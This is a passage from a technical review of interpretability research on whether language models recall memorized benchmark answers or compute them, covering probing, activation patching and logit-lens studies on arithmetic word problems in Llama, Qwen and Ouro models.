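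That p-value overstates the evidence. The researchers chose 128 questions that the trained model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Halving 50 random neurons on the same questions would show how much of the loss to expect from any similar disturbance. The unchanged scores on the clean benchmarks don't show whether the intervention spares reasoning, since the system never intervened there. Of the 79 flagged answers, 60 stayed correct, so most did not depend on those neurons at full strength.

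### General detectors of recall and reasoning

Other researchers have tried to build detectors that would work for any question. Such a detector learns from labeled examples, so what it learns to detect depends on what the labels mean.

In *RADAR*, Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell recall from reasoning in DialoGPT-medium, an older Microsoft chatbot. The classifiers used 37 features of the model's internal activity, such as how quickly its confidence rises through the layers and how narrowly its attention focuses. After training on 30 prompts, they correctly labelled 93% of 100 test prompts.

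However, the labels describe the prompts, not how the model processed them. "The capital of France is" counts as recall, and "If X is the capital of France, then X is" counts as reasoning. "2 + 2 equals" is recall, but a test prompt that asks for the sum of 10 and 15 is reasoning. A simpler rule, which labels prompts that begin with "If" as reasoning and all others as recall, gets seven of the paper's eight sample prompts right. Its one error is the sum of 10 and 15, which is among the ambiguous prompts, where RADAR made all seven of its errors. The 93% may therefore reflect differences in wording.

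Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, went further and disabled parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested it on 30 recall prompts, such as questions about capital cities, and 30 reasoning prompts, including puzzles about the grammar of unfamiliar languages. Disabling the components most active in recall lowered accuracy by 15% on the recall prompts and 2% on the reasoning prompts. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy by 3% on the recall prompts and 14% on the reasoning prompts. This is evidence that the model uses partly different components for the two sets, but tasks such as naming a capital and translating into Chickasaw differ in much more than whether the model has memorized the answer.

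Their map of the layers also disagrees with Yan and colleagues' map. Only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently qualified as specialized for reasoning, but layer 18 is part of the supposed trigger for retrieval in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model with the same number of layers.

A still simpler detector would use a single direction in the space of hidden states, or one weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Hong and colleagues (2025) reported that such a direction separates inputs that call for reasoning from inputs that call for memory. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B with 200 math problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 factual questions from the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA. Nabi used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as the direction. It classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, which matched the accuracy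 of a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in each hidden state.

A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 96%. Length alone gave about 96.5% in an early version with only MATH-500 and PopQA, and 65% after Nabi matched the lengths. Nabi therefore says only that the direction separates these groups of questions, not that it detects memorization.

The detector could hardly learn to tell recalled answers from computed ones, because the study labels every MATH-500 and GSM8K problem as reasoning. Even if the model had memorized a problem and recalled its answer, the correct label would still be "reasoning". Such a detector would probably label almost every item on a public math benchmark as reasoning, however the model had reached its answers.

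Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by GRPO on GSM8K. A newly fitted direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the old one averaged only 0.45 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A detector fitted to one version of a model may need refitting after further training.

A detector needs examples that differ in process but not in question to learn the difference between recall and computation. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a set of problems and their answers and one without, and keep the problems that only the first copy can answer directly. The detector would then have to tell the two copies apart by their hidden states, because both would get the same questions and a classifier that saw only the question text could do no better than guess.

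## Llama-3 on short word problems: what computing a direct answer looks like inside

A model is very unlikely to have memorized the answer to a problem that researchers generated for a single experiment, so if it answers directly and correctly, it almost certainly computed the answer, and its hidden states may show how. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on Meta's Llama-3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They first tested which part of a word problem makes direct answers fail, then looked inside the models.

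### Planning the calculation and carrying it out

To answer Jack's problem, a model has to work out that it should multiply 12 by 80 and divide by 6, and then do the arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues call these two skills abstraction and computation, and tested them separately by posing every problem in four forms. Here is how the forms would look for Jack's problem.

| Form | What the model gets | Correct reply | Skills needed |
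|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | The story with 12, 80 and 6 | 160 | Both |
| Bare arithmetic | 12 × 80 / 6 | 160 | Computation |
| Expression with numbers | The story with 12, 80 and 6 | 12 × 80 / 6 | Abstraction |
| Expression with symbols | The story with x, y and z | x × y / z | Abstraction |

The problems came from the GSM8K test set and from SVAMP, an easier set of one-step arithmetic word problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the symbolic versions of the GSM8K problems, and a program put the original numbers back in to check that each expression gave the official answer.

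Without written steps, Llama-3 8B gave a correct symbolic expression for 45.7% of the GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5 7B for 61.5% and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. The models did much worse when they had to produce a number. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained on GSM8K when it could write out its steps.

| Form | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
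| Full question | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Expression with symbols | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

A gain of 64.8 points means Llama-3 8B's direct score on bare arithmetic was at most 35.2%. Even when given the correct expression, the model failed about two times in three. Cheng and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is the main limit on direct answers, and that written steps help mostly with the arithmetic.

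On SVAMP, by contrast, even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well on the bare arithmetic, often better than on the expressions. A single operation is easy, so the difficulty in GSM8K seems to come from chaining several operations without writing anything down.

The comparison between expressions and numbers is not quite fair, because a model writes an expression one token at a time, and each new token can depend on the ones before it. For a GSM8K problem with five steps, the expression is a form of written working with the arithmetic left out. This is probably part of why further written steps added so little. A direct numerical answer requires the model to have the whole plan ready before its first token, and a model that can write the right expression may not have it.

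The symbolic scores may also be slightly too high. GPT-4o-mini graded them and agreed with a human check on 94% of 120 samples. In both of the disagreements the paper prints, GPT-4o-mini had accepted a wrong expression.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that lower scores on altered benchmarks, such as GSM-Symbolic, may come from arithmetic errors rather than poor reasoning. Suppose a model has to answer directly and finds the right plan for both Jack's books and Emily's notebooks, but can evaluate only 12 × 80 / 6 in one go, not 15 × 90 / 5. It will solve the original problem and fail the variant, just as a model that had memorized the answer 160 would.

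A researcher could check this by giving the model both expressions as bare arithmetic, without the stories. If the model can evaluate the first but not the second, the numbers explain its failure on the variant. If it can evaluate neither and still answers 160 to Jack's full question, the story must have supplied something the arithmetic did not, and recall becomes a good explanation. Cheng and colleagues report averages over whole datasets, so their results do not show how often either case occurs.

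### Operation, operands, result

For the internal analysis, Cheng and colleagues had a language model write 1,200 templates for short word problems and made 3,600 problems from them. Some problems need a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the others combine three numbers by adding and subtracting. All numbers are whole numbers up to 50, so that the model's tokenizer doesn't split them.

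The templates come in pairs with nearly the same wording. In one pair, someone has x apples and either gets y more or gives y away. A comparison within a pair keeps the topic and the numbers fixed and changes only the operation.

Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. They looked separately at the outputs of attention and the MLP in each layer. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found this order:

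- Around layers 13 and 14, attention brings in the operation. Tokens such as "+", "add" and "plus" score higher on addition problems, and the scores for "+" and "−" move apart.
- Around layers 15 and 16, attention brings in the operands, meaning the numbers to which the operation applies.
- From layer 18, the result appears, mainly through the MLPs.

Cheng and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether these layers affect the answer. For the operation, they paired an addition problem with a subtraction problem that had the same numbers, such as 5 + 3 and 5 − 3. They copied one hidden state from the addition run into the subtraction run and measured how far the output moved from 2 towards 8:

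effect = (D_patched − D_subtraction) / (D_addition − D_subtraction)

D is the model's score for 8 minus its score for 2. Suppose D is 6 in the addition run, −4 in the subtraction run and 1 after the patch. The effect is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, so patching this one state moved D halfway from its subtraction value to its addition value. An effect of 1 would mean the patch fully restored the preference for 8. To find the layers that handle the operands, the researchers kept the operation the same and changed the numbers, for example from 5 and 3 to 11 and 7.

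The patching results agreed with those from the logit lens. Patches that changed the operation began to work at about layer 13, patches that changed the operands became more effective at layers 15 and 16, and the effect of patching an MLP peaked at layer 18.

The two Qwen models followed a similar order, but in later layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the operation appeared around layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began around layers 22 and 23. In Qwen2.5 14B, these stages came at layers 29 to 32 and layer 36.

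The figures for Qwen2.5 7B weaken Yan and colleagues' case for retrieval in the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They placed the supposed trigger in layers 18 to 20, and the answer in their main example became prominent at layer 23. Cheng and colleagues found the operation and then the calculation in almost the same layers, on problems the model cannot have memorized. The two models were trained differently, so their layers may not do the same work. Still, ordinary arithmetic would make an answer prominent at about layer 23.

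### Turning 5 + 3 into 5 − 3

The most convincing experiment moves an operation from one problem into another. It uses a subtraction problem with letters in place of numbers, where someone has x apples and gives away y, and an addition problem where someone has 5 apples and gets 3 more.

The researcher runs the model on the problem with letters and saves the hidden state at the last token after a middle layer, say layer 14. This state contains the operation, subtraction, but the only operands it can contain are letters. The researcher then runs the model on the problem with 5 and 3, which it would normally answer with 8, replaces the last token's hidden state at layer 14 with the saved one, and lets the run continue.

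The states at the earlier tokens are unchanged, so they still hold the 5 and the 3. In the next layers, attention brings those two numbers to the last token, which holds the subtraction from the other problem. The MLPs then compute 5 − 3, and the model's preferred answer changes from 8 to 2.

Neither original run would have given a 2. The problem with letters contains no numbers, and the correct answer to the apple problem is 8. Getting 2 requires the subtraction from the letter problem and the numbers from the apple problem, so the later layers must have combined them. If the model had stored the answer 8 with the wording of the apple problem, replacing the state might have left the 8 in place or ruined the answer, but we wouldn't expect it to produce exactly 5 − 3.

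Cheng and colleagues averaged over many problems, so the result does not depend on one pair of numbers. The probability of the new answer began to rise with patches at layer 13 and was highest at layer 15, where it exceeded that of the old answer. The results were almost the same whether the two problems had similar wording or came from unrelated templates. Patching in multiplication or division also changed the answers to addition problems in the expected way. However, these results are average log-probabilities, which do not show how often the model would have output the new answer.

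In a second version, both problems used numbers, and the researchers copied states from a run on 5 + 3 into a run on 11 − 7. Which answer becomes more likely should depend on what the copied state already contains.

| Layer of the copied state | What it should contain | Answer that should gain |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition | 18, from 11 + 7 |
| 15–16 | Addition, and increasingly the 5 and 3 | 8, while 18 falls back |
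| 18 | Everything needed for 5 + 3 | 8 |

Llama-3 8B behaved as the table predicts. The probability of 18 rose with patches at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15. The probability of 8 rose from layer 13 and levelled off by layer 18. Like the 2, the 18 is useful evidence because it answers neither problem and depends on numbers that the patch did not touch.

### From one step to GSM8K

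These experiments demonstrate that a model can compute a direct answer from the values in a question. They are much less informative about Jack's problem, because a one-step problem has no intermediate value. Both operands are in the question, and the result is the answer. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a model that computes 160 would hold 960 in readable form as an intermediate value.

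The arithmetic is also very easy. With numbers up to 50, there are only 2,500 ordered pairs for each operation, and most of them probably appear many times in a model's training data. The MLPs around layer 18 may look up 5 + 3 = 8 as a stored fact. The answer still counts as computed, because the operation and numbers in the question determine which fact is looked up. But this kind of lookup may not extend to 12 × 80, and larger products may require other layers.

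Some of the templates may also have the wrong label. In one printed pair, the paper labels saving y gigabytes of photos to a disk with x gigabytes free as addition, and adding y gigabytes of storage as subtraction. Such errors would make the patching results less clear, but are unlikely to have produced them.

Llama-3 8B got only 16.5% of the two-step problems right, even though they just required adding and subtracting three small numbers. Cheng and colleagues therefore analysed two-step problems only in the Qwen models. The layers listed for Llama-3 8B apply to one-step problems, which GSM8K does not contain.

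*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, by Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), tested similar models on the full GSM8K test set. Llama 3.1 8B got 84.6% right with written steps and 8.7% without them, while Qwen2.5 7B got 89.2% and 19.8%. Llama's low direct score fits the idea that a model needs both skills. If the two skills failed independently, Llama-3 8B's direct score would be at most 0.457 × 0.352, or 16%, based on the figures from Cheng and colleagues.

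Mehrafarin and colleagues then copied hidden states from the written solutions into runs where the prompt asked for a direct answer. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer. They patched from every token of the solution at about half the layers, so a 150-token solution allowed some 2,400 attempts, and the model could write out steps after each patch. The 99.5% figure therefore doesn't prove that single hidden states contain the answers. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the numbers in the calculations. Many of the successful patches probably made the model start working the problem out in text rather than supplying a finished result.

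He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied how many dependent steps a model can do without writing them out. In their task, an object starts in one of 60 orientations, the prompt lists rotations to apply in order, and the model has to name the final orientation. Guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. Small models they trained on an abstract version of the task could follow about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. But when they described the task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, none scored above 3% without written steps, even with only four rotations. The Qwen3 models have far more layers than the small ones, so depth alone cannot explain their failure. A model also needs training that teaches it to do the particular steps internally.

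He and colleagues also removed the written reasoning from three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. The models still got 13% to 33% of the problems right, with the largest model doing best. He and colleagues interpret these problems as the part of the benchmark that a model can solve without any serial computation. That may be true, but recalling a memorized answer needs no serial computation either, so this score on a public benchmark can include recalled answers and doesn't cleanly measure what a model can compute.

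### What frontier models can answer directly

Larger and newer models compute much more without writing, as GPT-5.1's 54% on Lan and colleagues' number-changed GSM8K problems showed.

For harder problems, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a "time horizon" in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. This is how long a problem takes a human when a model answers problems of that length correctly half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when answering a set of easy math problems directly, and Greenblatt found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The minutes are approximate because Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical AIME participant would need.

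In February 2026, Anthropic used the same problems in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 2.4 minutes, which rose to 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated each problem five times. Extra text seems to let a model do more computation even if the text contains no working. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that filler such as "1 2 3" gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited benefit. It thinks this extra computation has to run almost entirely in parallel. A direct-answer test should therefore use the same amount of surrounding text for originals and variants.

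Opus 4.6 also scored well on AIME 2025 without written steps, although most of those problems take experienced people at least 10 minutes. Anthropic attributes this to benchmark leakage rather than strong hidden reasoning. That explanation is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole, because a model with a horizon of 2.4 minutes should fail most problems of that length.

Evidence from a time horizon is weaker for a single problem, because the horizon marks a 50% success rate and the model will sometimes solve longer problems too. Human time is also an imperfect guide to what a model finds hard. A person may spend eight of ten minutes looking for the right idea, while a model that learned the method in training may need only a short calculation. Comparing problems of different lengths would help. If the model computes its answers, its direct accuracy should fall as the problems get longer.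 If it recalls them, there is no particular reason to expect a fall.

The argument also weakens as models improve. If the horizon has kept doubling every nine months, it would have grown from 3.5 minutes at the end of 2025 to nearly 9 minutes by December 2026. A model with that horizon could plausibly compute many answers that would have been strong evidence of recall a year earlier.

Arithmetic with long numbers remained difficult for the frontier models of 2025. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.8% with maximal reasoning to 14.2% with minimal reasoning on multiplication, and from 98.4% to 76.6% on addition. The scoring required the first 15 significant digits to match, so these tasks were far harder than the arithmetic in GSM8K. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most models instructed to write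 only the answer to an addition made errors by the time the numbers had 20 digits. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided the decline in accuracy. So number-changed variants with longer numbers could still produce a misleading drop in accuracy in a much stronger model than Llama-3 8B.

A correct direct answer is stronger evidence of recall when it comes from a weaker model. Suppose two models have each memorized the answers to a tenth of a benchmark. One can compute 9% of the remaining answers directly, roughly like Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and the other can compute 54%, like GPT-5.1. The weaker model gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 18%, of the problems right, and 55% of its correct answers are recalled. The stronger model gets 59% right, and 17% of its correct answers are recalled.

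## When a probe finds no intermediate value: absent, or only unreadable?

Suppose a model answers 160 to Jack's problem, and a researcher's probe for 960, the product of 12 and 80, fails. The model may still have computed the answer rather than recalled it. It may have divided first and never needed the 960. It may hold the 960 at a token the researcher did not probe. Or the 960 may be in the probed state in a form the probe cannot read.

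A value is *present* in a hidden state if the state encodes it in some form. It is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the state on a new question, and *used* if replacing it changes the model's answer accordingly. Researchers have often conflated these properties. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes early papers that took a failed probe to mean that the information was absent, or at least not usable.

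### Missing steps in problems nobody had seen

Yu (2024) looked for intermediate values in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*. Yu generated 2,000 problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and told the model to give A directly. In this example, the values from E to A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. All values were between 0 and 19, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

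At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the first and last values in the later layers, but hardly any of those between them. Yet the model solved 99.8% of the three-step problems, 83.2% of the four-step ones and 65.2% of the five-step ones. Yu suggested that the model was relying on "rich experience" to guess the answers.

That experience can't have consisted of stored answers to these five-step problems, because Yu drew them at random from 3.2 million possibilities. A missing intermediate value is therefore not evidence of recall by itself.

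The intermediate values may be absent because the model uses a valid shortcut. In Yu's problems, the letter always comes first in its line (E − 5, never 5 − E), so A is 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1. A model can add up those numbers in any order without ever forming the 3, the 5 or the 10. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found this shortcut in small models trained on similar problems with the lines in random order. The models failed when a line subtracted a letter from a number, and the paper reports the same weakness in leading large models.

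Alternatively, Yu may have looked in the wrong place. When Lin and colleagues always put the lines in order, their model worked out each result at the end of its line and passed it to the next line in later layers. It solved all test problems with up to five steps and 99% of those with six. In a model like that, a probe at the last token of the prompt could miss every intermediate result. Yu's own data give some support to this explanation. Reversing the order of the lines cut Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems from 65.2% to 14.9%, although the sum was the same. The model therefore seems to have relied on reading the lines in order.

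Yu did find intermediate values at the last token of a Mistral model that other researchers had trained to answer without writing out its steps. The values became readable one after another in successive layers, so the probe could detect them when they were present. But this smaller model solved only 78.2% of the three-step problems and 4.8% of the five-step ones, so readable steps did not coincide with higher accuracy.

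Whether a researcher can read an intermediate value also depends on the tool. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same four layers repeatedly. On 67 problems that the model solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result (here 6) did not become prominent before the final answer (7). But after the fourth of those layers, the logit lens decoded the hidden state into words like "friendships", while the model's own closing layers decoded the same state into digits. Lu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out hidden steps.

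### Sub-answers before and during the written steps

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) probed every token and layer, so they were less likely to miss a value by looking in the wrong place. Their main test problems have the form A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, where B is the intermediate value. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no arithmetic expression with the training problems. They counted a value as computed once a probe read it with more than 90% accuracy.

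Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write its steps, the best probe read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Within the written steps, both figures were above 97%. Eight other models showed the same pattern, with probe accuracy for B between 29% and 67% before the steps began. Patching hidden states from the question part had almost no effect on the values Qwen2.5-7B wrote later. The researchers concluded that models compute their answers while they write.

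The 50.5% is hard to interpret. It is well above chance, so the model may have partly computed B, or the probe may have derived B from the 2 and the 3.

In an appendix, Kudo and colleagues also tested direct answers. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of the problems, but no probe reached the 90% threshold. The best probe on the question part read B with 69.1% accuracy, so on at least about 9% of the problems, the model must have answered correctly while that probe misread B. Applying the threshold strictly would wrongly imply that the model computed none of its correct answers.

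### A digit that is present but hard to read

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests whether an ordinary probe can find even a digit that the question states outright. Aur Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, tested two Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models, which run their layers up to four times, and registered most of the analyses in advance.

For Jack's problem, the method would make ten copies of the question, with 80 through 89 pages to the inch. These models give each digit its own token, so any two copies differ in only one token. Merin made 137 such sets from 77 questions and looked at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

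An ordinary probe sees one prompt at a time and has to work on kinds of question that it has not met before. A minimal-pair probe gets the same hidden states after the researcher subtracts each family's average. In simplified form, if q is what the question contributes to the state and d is what the digit contributes, then

state = q + d

family average = q + (average d)

state − family average = d − (average d)

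The question's contribution disappears. The table shows each probe's accuracy at predicting the digit, where chance is 10%. The last column gives the best result for single prompts with much more training data.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe | Best single-prompt probe (training questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% | 36% (5,249) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79% on average | 14–17% | 31% (45,249) |
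| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% | 19% (5,249) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% | 52% (45,249) |

The digit is clearly present at the last token, but the ordinary probe can barely read it. Even the 52% comes from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer Merin tested exceeded 29%.

The digit can be hard to read because it changes the state very little, while the state varies a lot between questions, partly along the same directions. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among ten copies of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. Similarly, bathroom scales can show that someone has picked up a phone if you weigh the same person twice, but not if you weigh a different person each time.

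To check this explanation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Merin replaced the digit with one of ten random words. The words changed the last token's state more than the digit had, and the ordinary probe's accuracy rose to between 24% and 74%, depending on the layer. Random noise in place of a different digit changed the state about as little as the digit had, and was about as hard to read.

The minimal-pair probe needs other versions of the same question, so it can't replace an ordinary probe. It shows that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a new prompt alone. The gap between the two probes depends on how much the questions vary. On bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the ordinary probe read both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. A probe for Jack's problem should therefore do much better when trained on the same story with other numbers than when trained on all of GSM8K.

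Yu also used problems with a fixed format, as did Kudo and colleagues, so variation between questions is a weaker explanation for the values they could not find. But a probe can miss a value even when the format is fixed. When Merin repeated the experiment of Kudo and colleagues, an ordinary probe at the last prompt token read the first digit of B's equation with only 59% accuracy, compared with 100% using minimal pairs. Under the 90% threshold, that digit would have counted as missing at that token, even though it appears in the question.

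All of this concerns copied digits, and nobody has shown that a computed value such as 960 is equally hard to read in a language model. In small transformers that Merin trained on data whose wording did not vary, ordinary probes read a computed value almost perfectly.

### A successful probe may only be reading the inputs

The copied digit also casts doubt on successful probes. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 benches, and the minimal-pair probe could read the last digit of that number from Ouro-1.4B's final prompt token with at least 96% accuracy. It could also read the benches' colour. If the last token holds traces of every input, a probe for a total may itself be computing the total from those traces.

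In Jack's problem, a probe could easily find the product of 12 and 80 even if the model never multiplied them. Suppose the hidden state encodes the size of each number separately, on a logarithmic scale. Since log 12 + log 80 = log 960, a probe can recover the product just by adding.

Even when a probe can read a value, the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property with models whose task did not, and found that probes read the property about equally well in both. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from hidden states and found that the effect on predictions could not be inferred from how well a probe read those properties. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing them by intervening on the model.

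### Four tests for a computed value

Merin combined several such checks into a protocol. In one application, Merin used it to test Ouro-1.4B on word problems whose answers have the form a + b − c. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and then uses 13. The model never writes down a + b, which is 60 here.

The protocol first tests whether the hidden state contains more than copies of the inputs. The researcher varies a and b together, then trains one probe on the hidden states and another on only the digits of a and b. If the state only held separate codes for the two numbers, the first probe could do no better than the second. Any extra accuracy means the model has combined the two numbers somehow.

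Combining two numbers is not the same as adding them, so the next test asks whether the value *follows the operation*. Each problem has a twin in which someone takes stickers from Maya instead of giving them to her. A random mixture of a and b would make a + b and a − b readable in both versions, but a computed value should switch from the sum to the difference. After removing the copies and the answer from the states, Merin measured what share of the remaining variation each of the two explains:

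D₊ = share(a + b) − share(a − b), on the addition problems

D₋ = share(a − b) − share(a + b), on the subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A constant preference for sums would raise D₊ and lower D₋ equally, so it cancels out in their average, I. In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, the sum explained 0.006 of the variation on the addition problems and the difference 0.004. On the subtraction problems, the difference explained 0.008 and the sum 0.001. This gives I = (0.002 + 0.007) / 2 = 0.0045, which is about 0.63 of the average share explained by the value each problem needs.

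To decide whether 0.63 is *beyond generic mixing*, Merin simulated 420 sets of hidden states that contained copies of the inputs and random mixtures of them, but no sum or difference. The highest ratio was 0.19, and the protocol requires at least 0.30. Ouro-1.4B passes, though the signal makes up less than 1% of the variation. The signal may also be there because the model found the answer some other way, since the answer plus c equals a + b.

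The last test checks whether the model *uses* the value. The researcher finds the directions in the hidden state that encode it, replaces that part of the state with the corresponding part from another problem, and checks whether the output changes to match the new value. Doing the same with random directions gives a baseline.

A test that replaces an intermediate value has to leave the copied inputs unchanged, because changing them would also change the answer. In one test on problems like those of Kudo and colleagues, replacing the directions for B changed the B that the model wrote in 30% of pairs. The rate fell to 2% once Merin excluded the directions that also encoded the copied digit. In Ouro-1.4B, replacing the directions for a + b changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the value of a + b.

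### Checking the tests where the answer is known

Tests this strict could easily miss real computations, so Merin ran positive controls. The first version of the operation test, which compared probe accuracies, failed its control. It did not detect a sub-answer's value one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it, when the model must have had that value ready. At that token, probes could read even random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the correct function from the random ones.

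Merin replaced that version with the one based on shares of variation, which passed two new controls in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. But in small transformers, it also gave a positive result at tokens where the value was present but unused. A positive result can therefore support a claim that a value is present, but the last test is needed to support a claim that the model uses it.

One control for the test of use was a two-step question with no arithmetic: "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer it, a model has to identify the country from the city, but it never writes the country's name. Merin used 1,038 cities in 25 countries that Qwen2.5-7B knew, and tried to change the answer to another country's capital.

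| Token | Country readable, from layer 12 on | Capital changes with the country's directions | Capital changes with the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the city's name | 94–96% | 79% | 85% |
| End of the prompt | 92–100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns come from replacements in layers 8 to 16. A probe would find the country at both the city's name and the end of the prompt, but the model uses it only at the city's name, and apparently takes it from there to find the capital.

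*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar route in other models. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the models typically identified John Lennon at the word "Imagine" in early layers and Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt in later ones. The researchers put hidden states into a second prompt that made the model describe their contents. In some early layers, this revealed the intermediate name even though it was not among the top tokens in a projection like the logit lens.

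The same separation appears in a small model trained to reason through six hidden steps instead of written ones. Liang and Pan (2026, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*) could read the intermediate value of a two-step problem throughout the six hidden steps, but patching it restored the correct answer only in the early hidden steps. On problems with four or more steps, they could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values.

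Testing whether the model used the country was easy because the directions for the country hardly overlapped with those for the city's name. A weakly represented intermediate value in an arithmetic problem could still go undetected.

### Do direct answers carry a sub-answer forward?

Merin then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B works out B in advance when it answers Kudo and colleagues' problems directly. An ordinary probe at the last prompt token read B with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the whole hidden state at that token had practically no effect on the answer, so the model was not using the information the probe read there.

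The model might still carry B through other tokens. To find out, Merin paired problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. For example:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, A = ?
- A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2, A = ?

Both answers are 6, but B is 5 in the first problem and 4 in the second. Five tokens lie between B's equation and the token just before the answer. Merin replaced the first problem's hidden states at all five, in every layer, with the second problem's. If those tokens carry B forward, the model should now compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems.

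As a positive control, Merin replaced the state at the token for the digit that differs in B's equation, here the 3. A second experiment used pairs with different answers, so the model would give the second problem's answer whether the state carried B or a finished answer. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer in 1,000 pairs of each kind.

| Pairs | States replaced | First digit of B's equation differs | Second digit differs |
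|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Five tokens after B's equation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Same answer | The digit's own token | 90% | 88% |
| Different answers | Five tokens after B's equation | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Different answers | The digit's own token | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The model almost never carries B forward as a separate value. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues, but the replacement is much better evidence than a probe's failure because it covers everything those five tokens hold, whether or not a probe can read it. The 8% could still reflect a weak early version of the answer, or of B together with the other number. Most of that 8% came from the equals sign just before the answer.

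The model rereads the digits themselves in its later layers instead of carrying B forward. Replacing a digit's token in a single layer changed many answers as late as layer 22 of 28, but almost none at layer 23. The answer seems to form in the last few layers, at the token just before the model writes it. The experiment doesn't show whether B forms there as a separate step.

The re-test used only one of the nine models and only correctly answered problems with single-digit numbers, so other models may carry sub-answers forward. But if a model solved Jack's problem without carrying sub-answers forward, a probe of every token in the question could find no 960 that the model uses, even though the model had computed the 160.

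As Merin points out, a memorized lookup table would also require the model to read the digits late. The same-answer problems contain at most 240 combinations of digits and signs, so a model could plausibly have learned the result of each one. Like the stored sums that Llama-3 may look up, these results would still count as computed answers. If a model had stored only one published problem and its answer, there would be no reason to expect it to give the right answer after a researcher replaced one digit.

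Without that replacement, however, recall and computation could look alike, since a model may also need to read the numbers in Jack's problem before it recalls the 160. Failing to find the 960 does not distinguish them, and finding it may not either, because intermediate results can still appear when a model has memorized the answer.

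## When a memorized answer leaves the computation running

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to infer which answers a model had memorized. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training small transformers on data that included some false answers. A model that follows the rules of addition won't arrive at a false sum, so a model that gives the false sum from its training data must have memorized it.

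### Training on false answers

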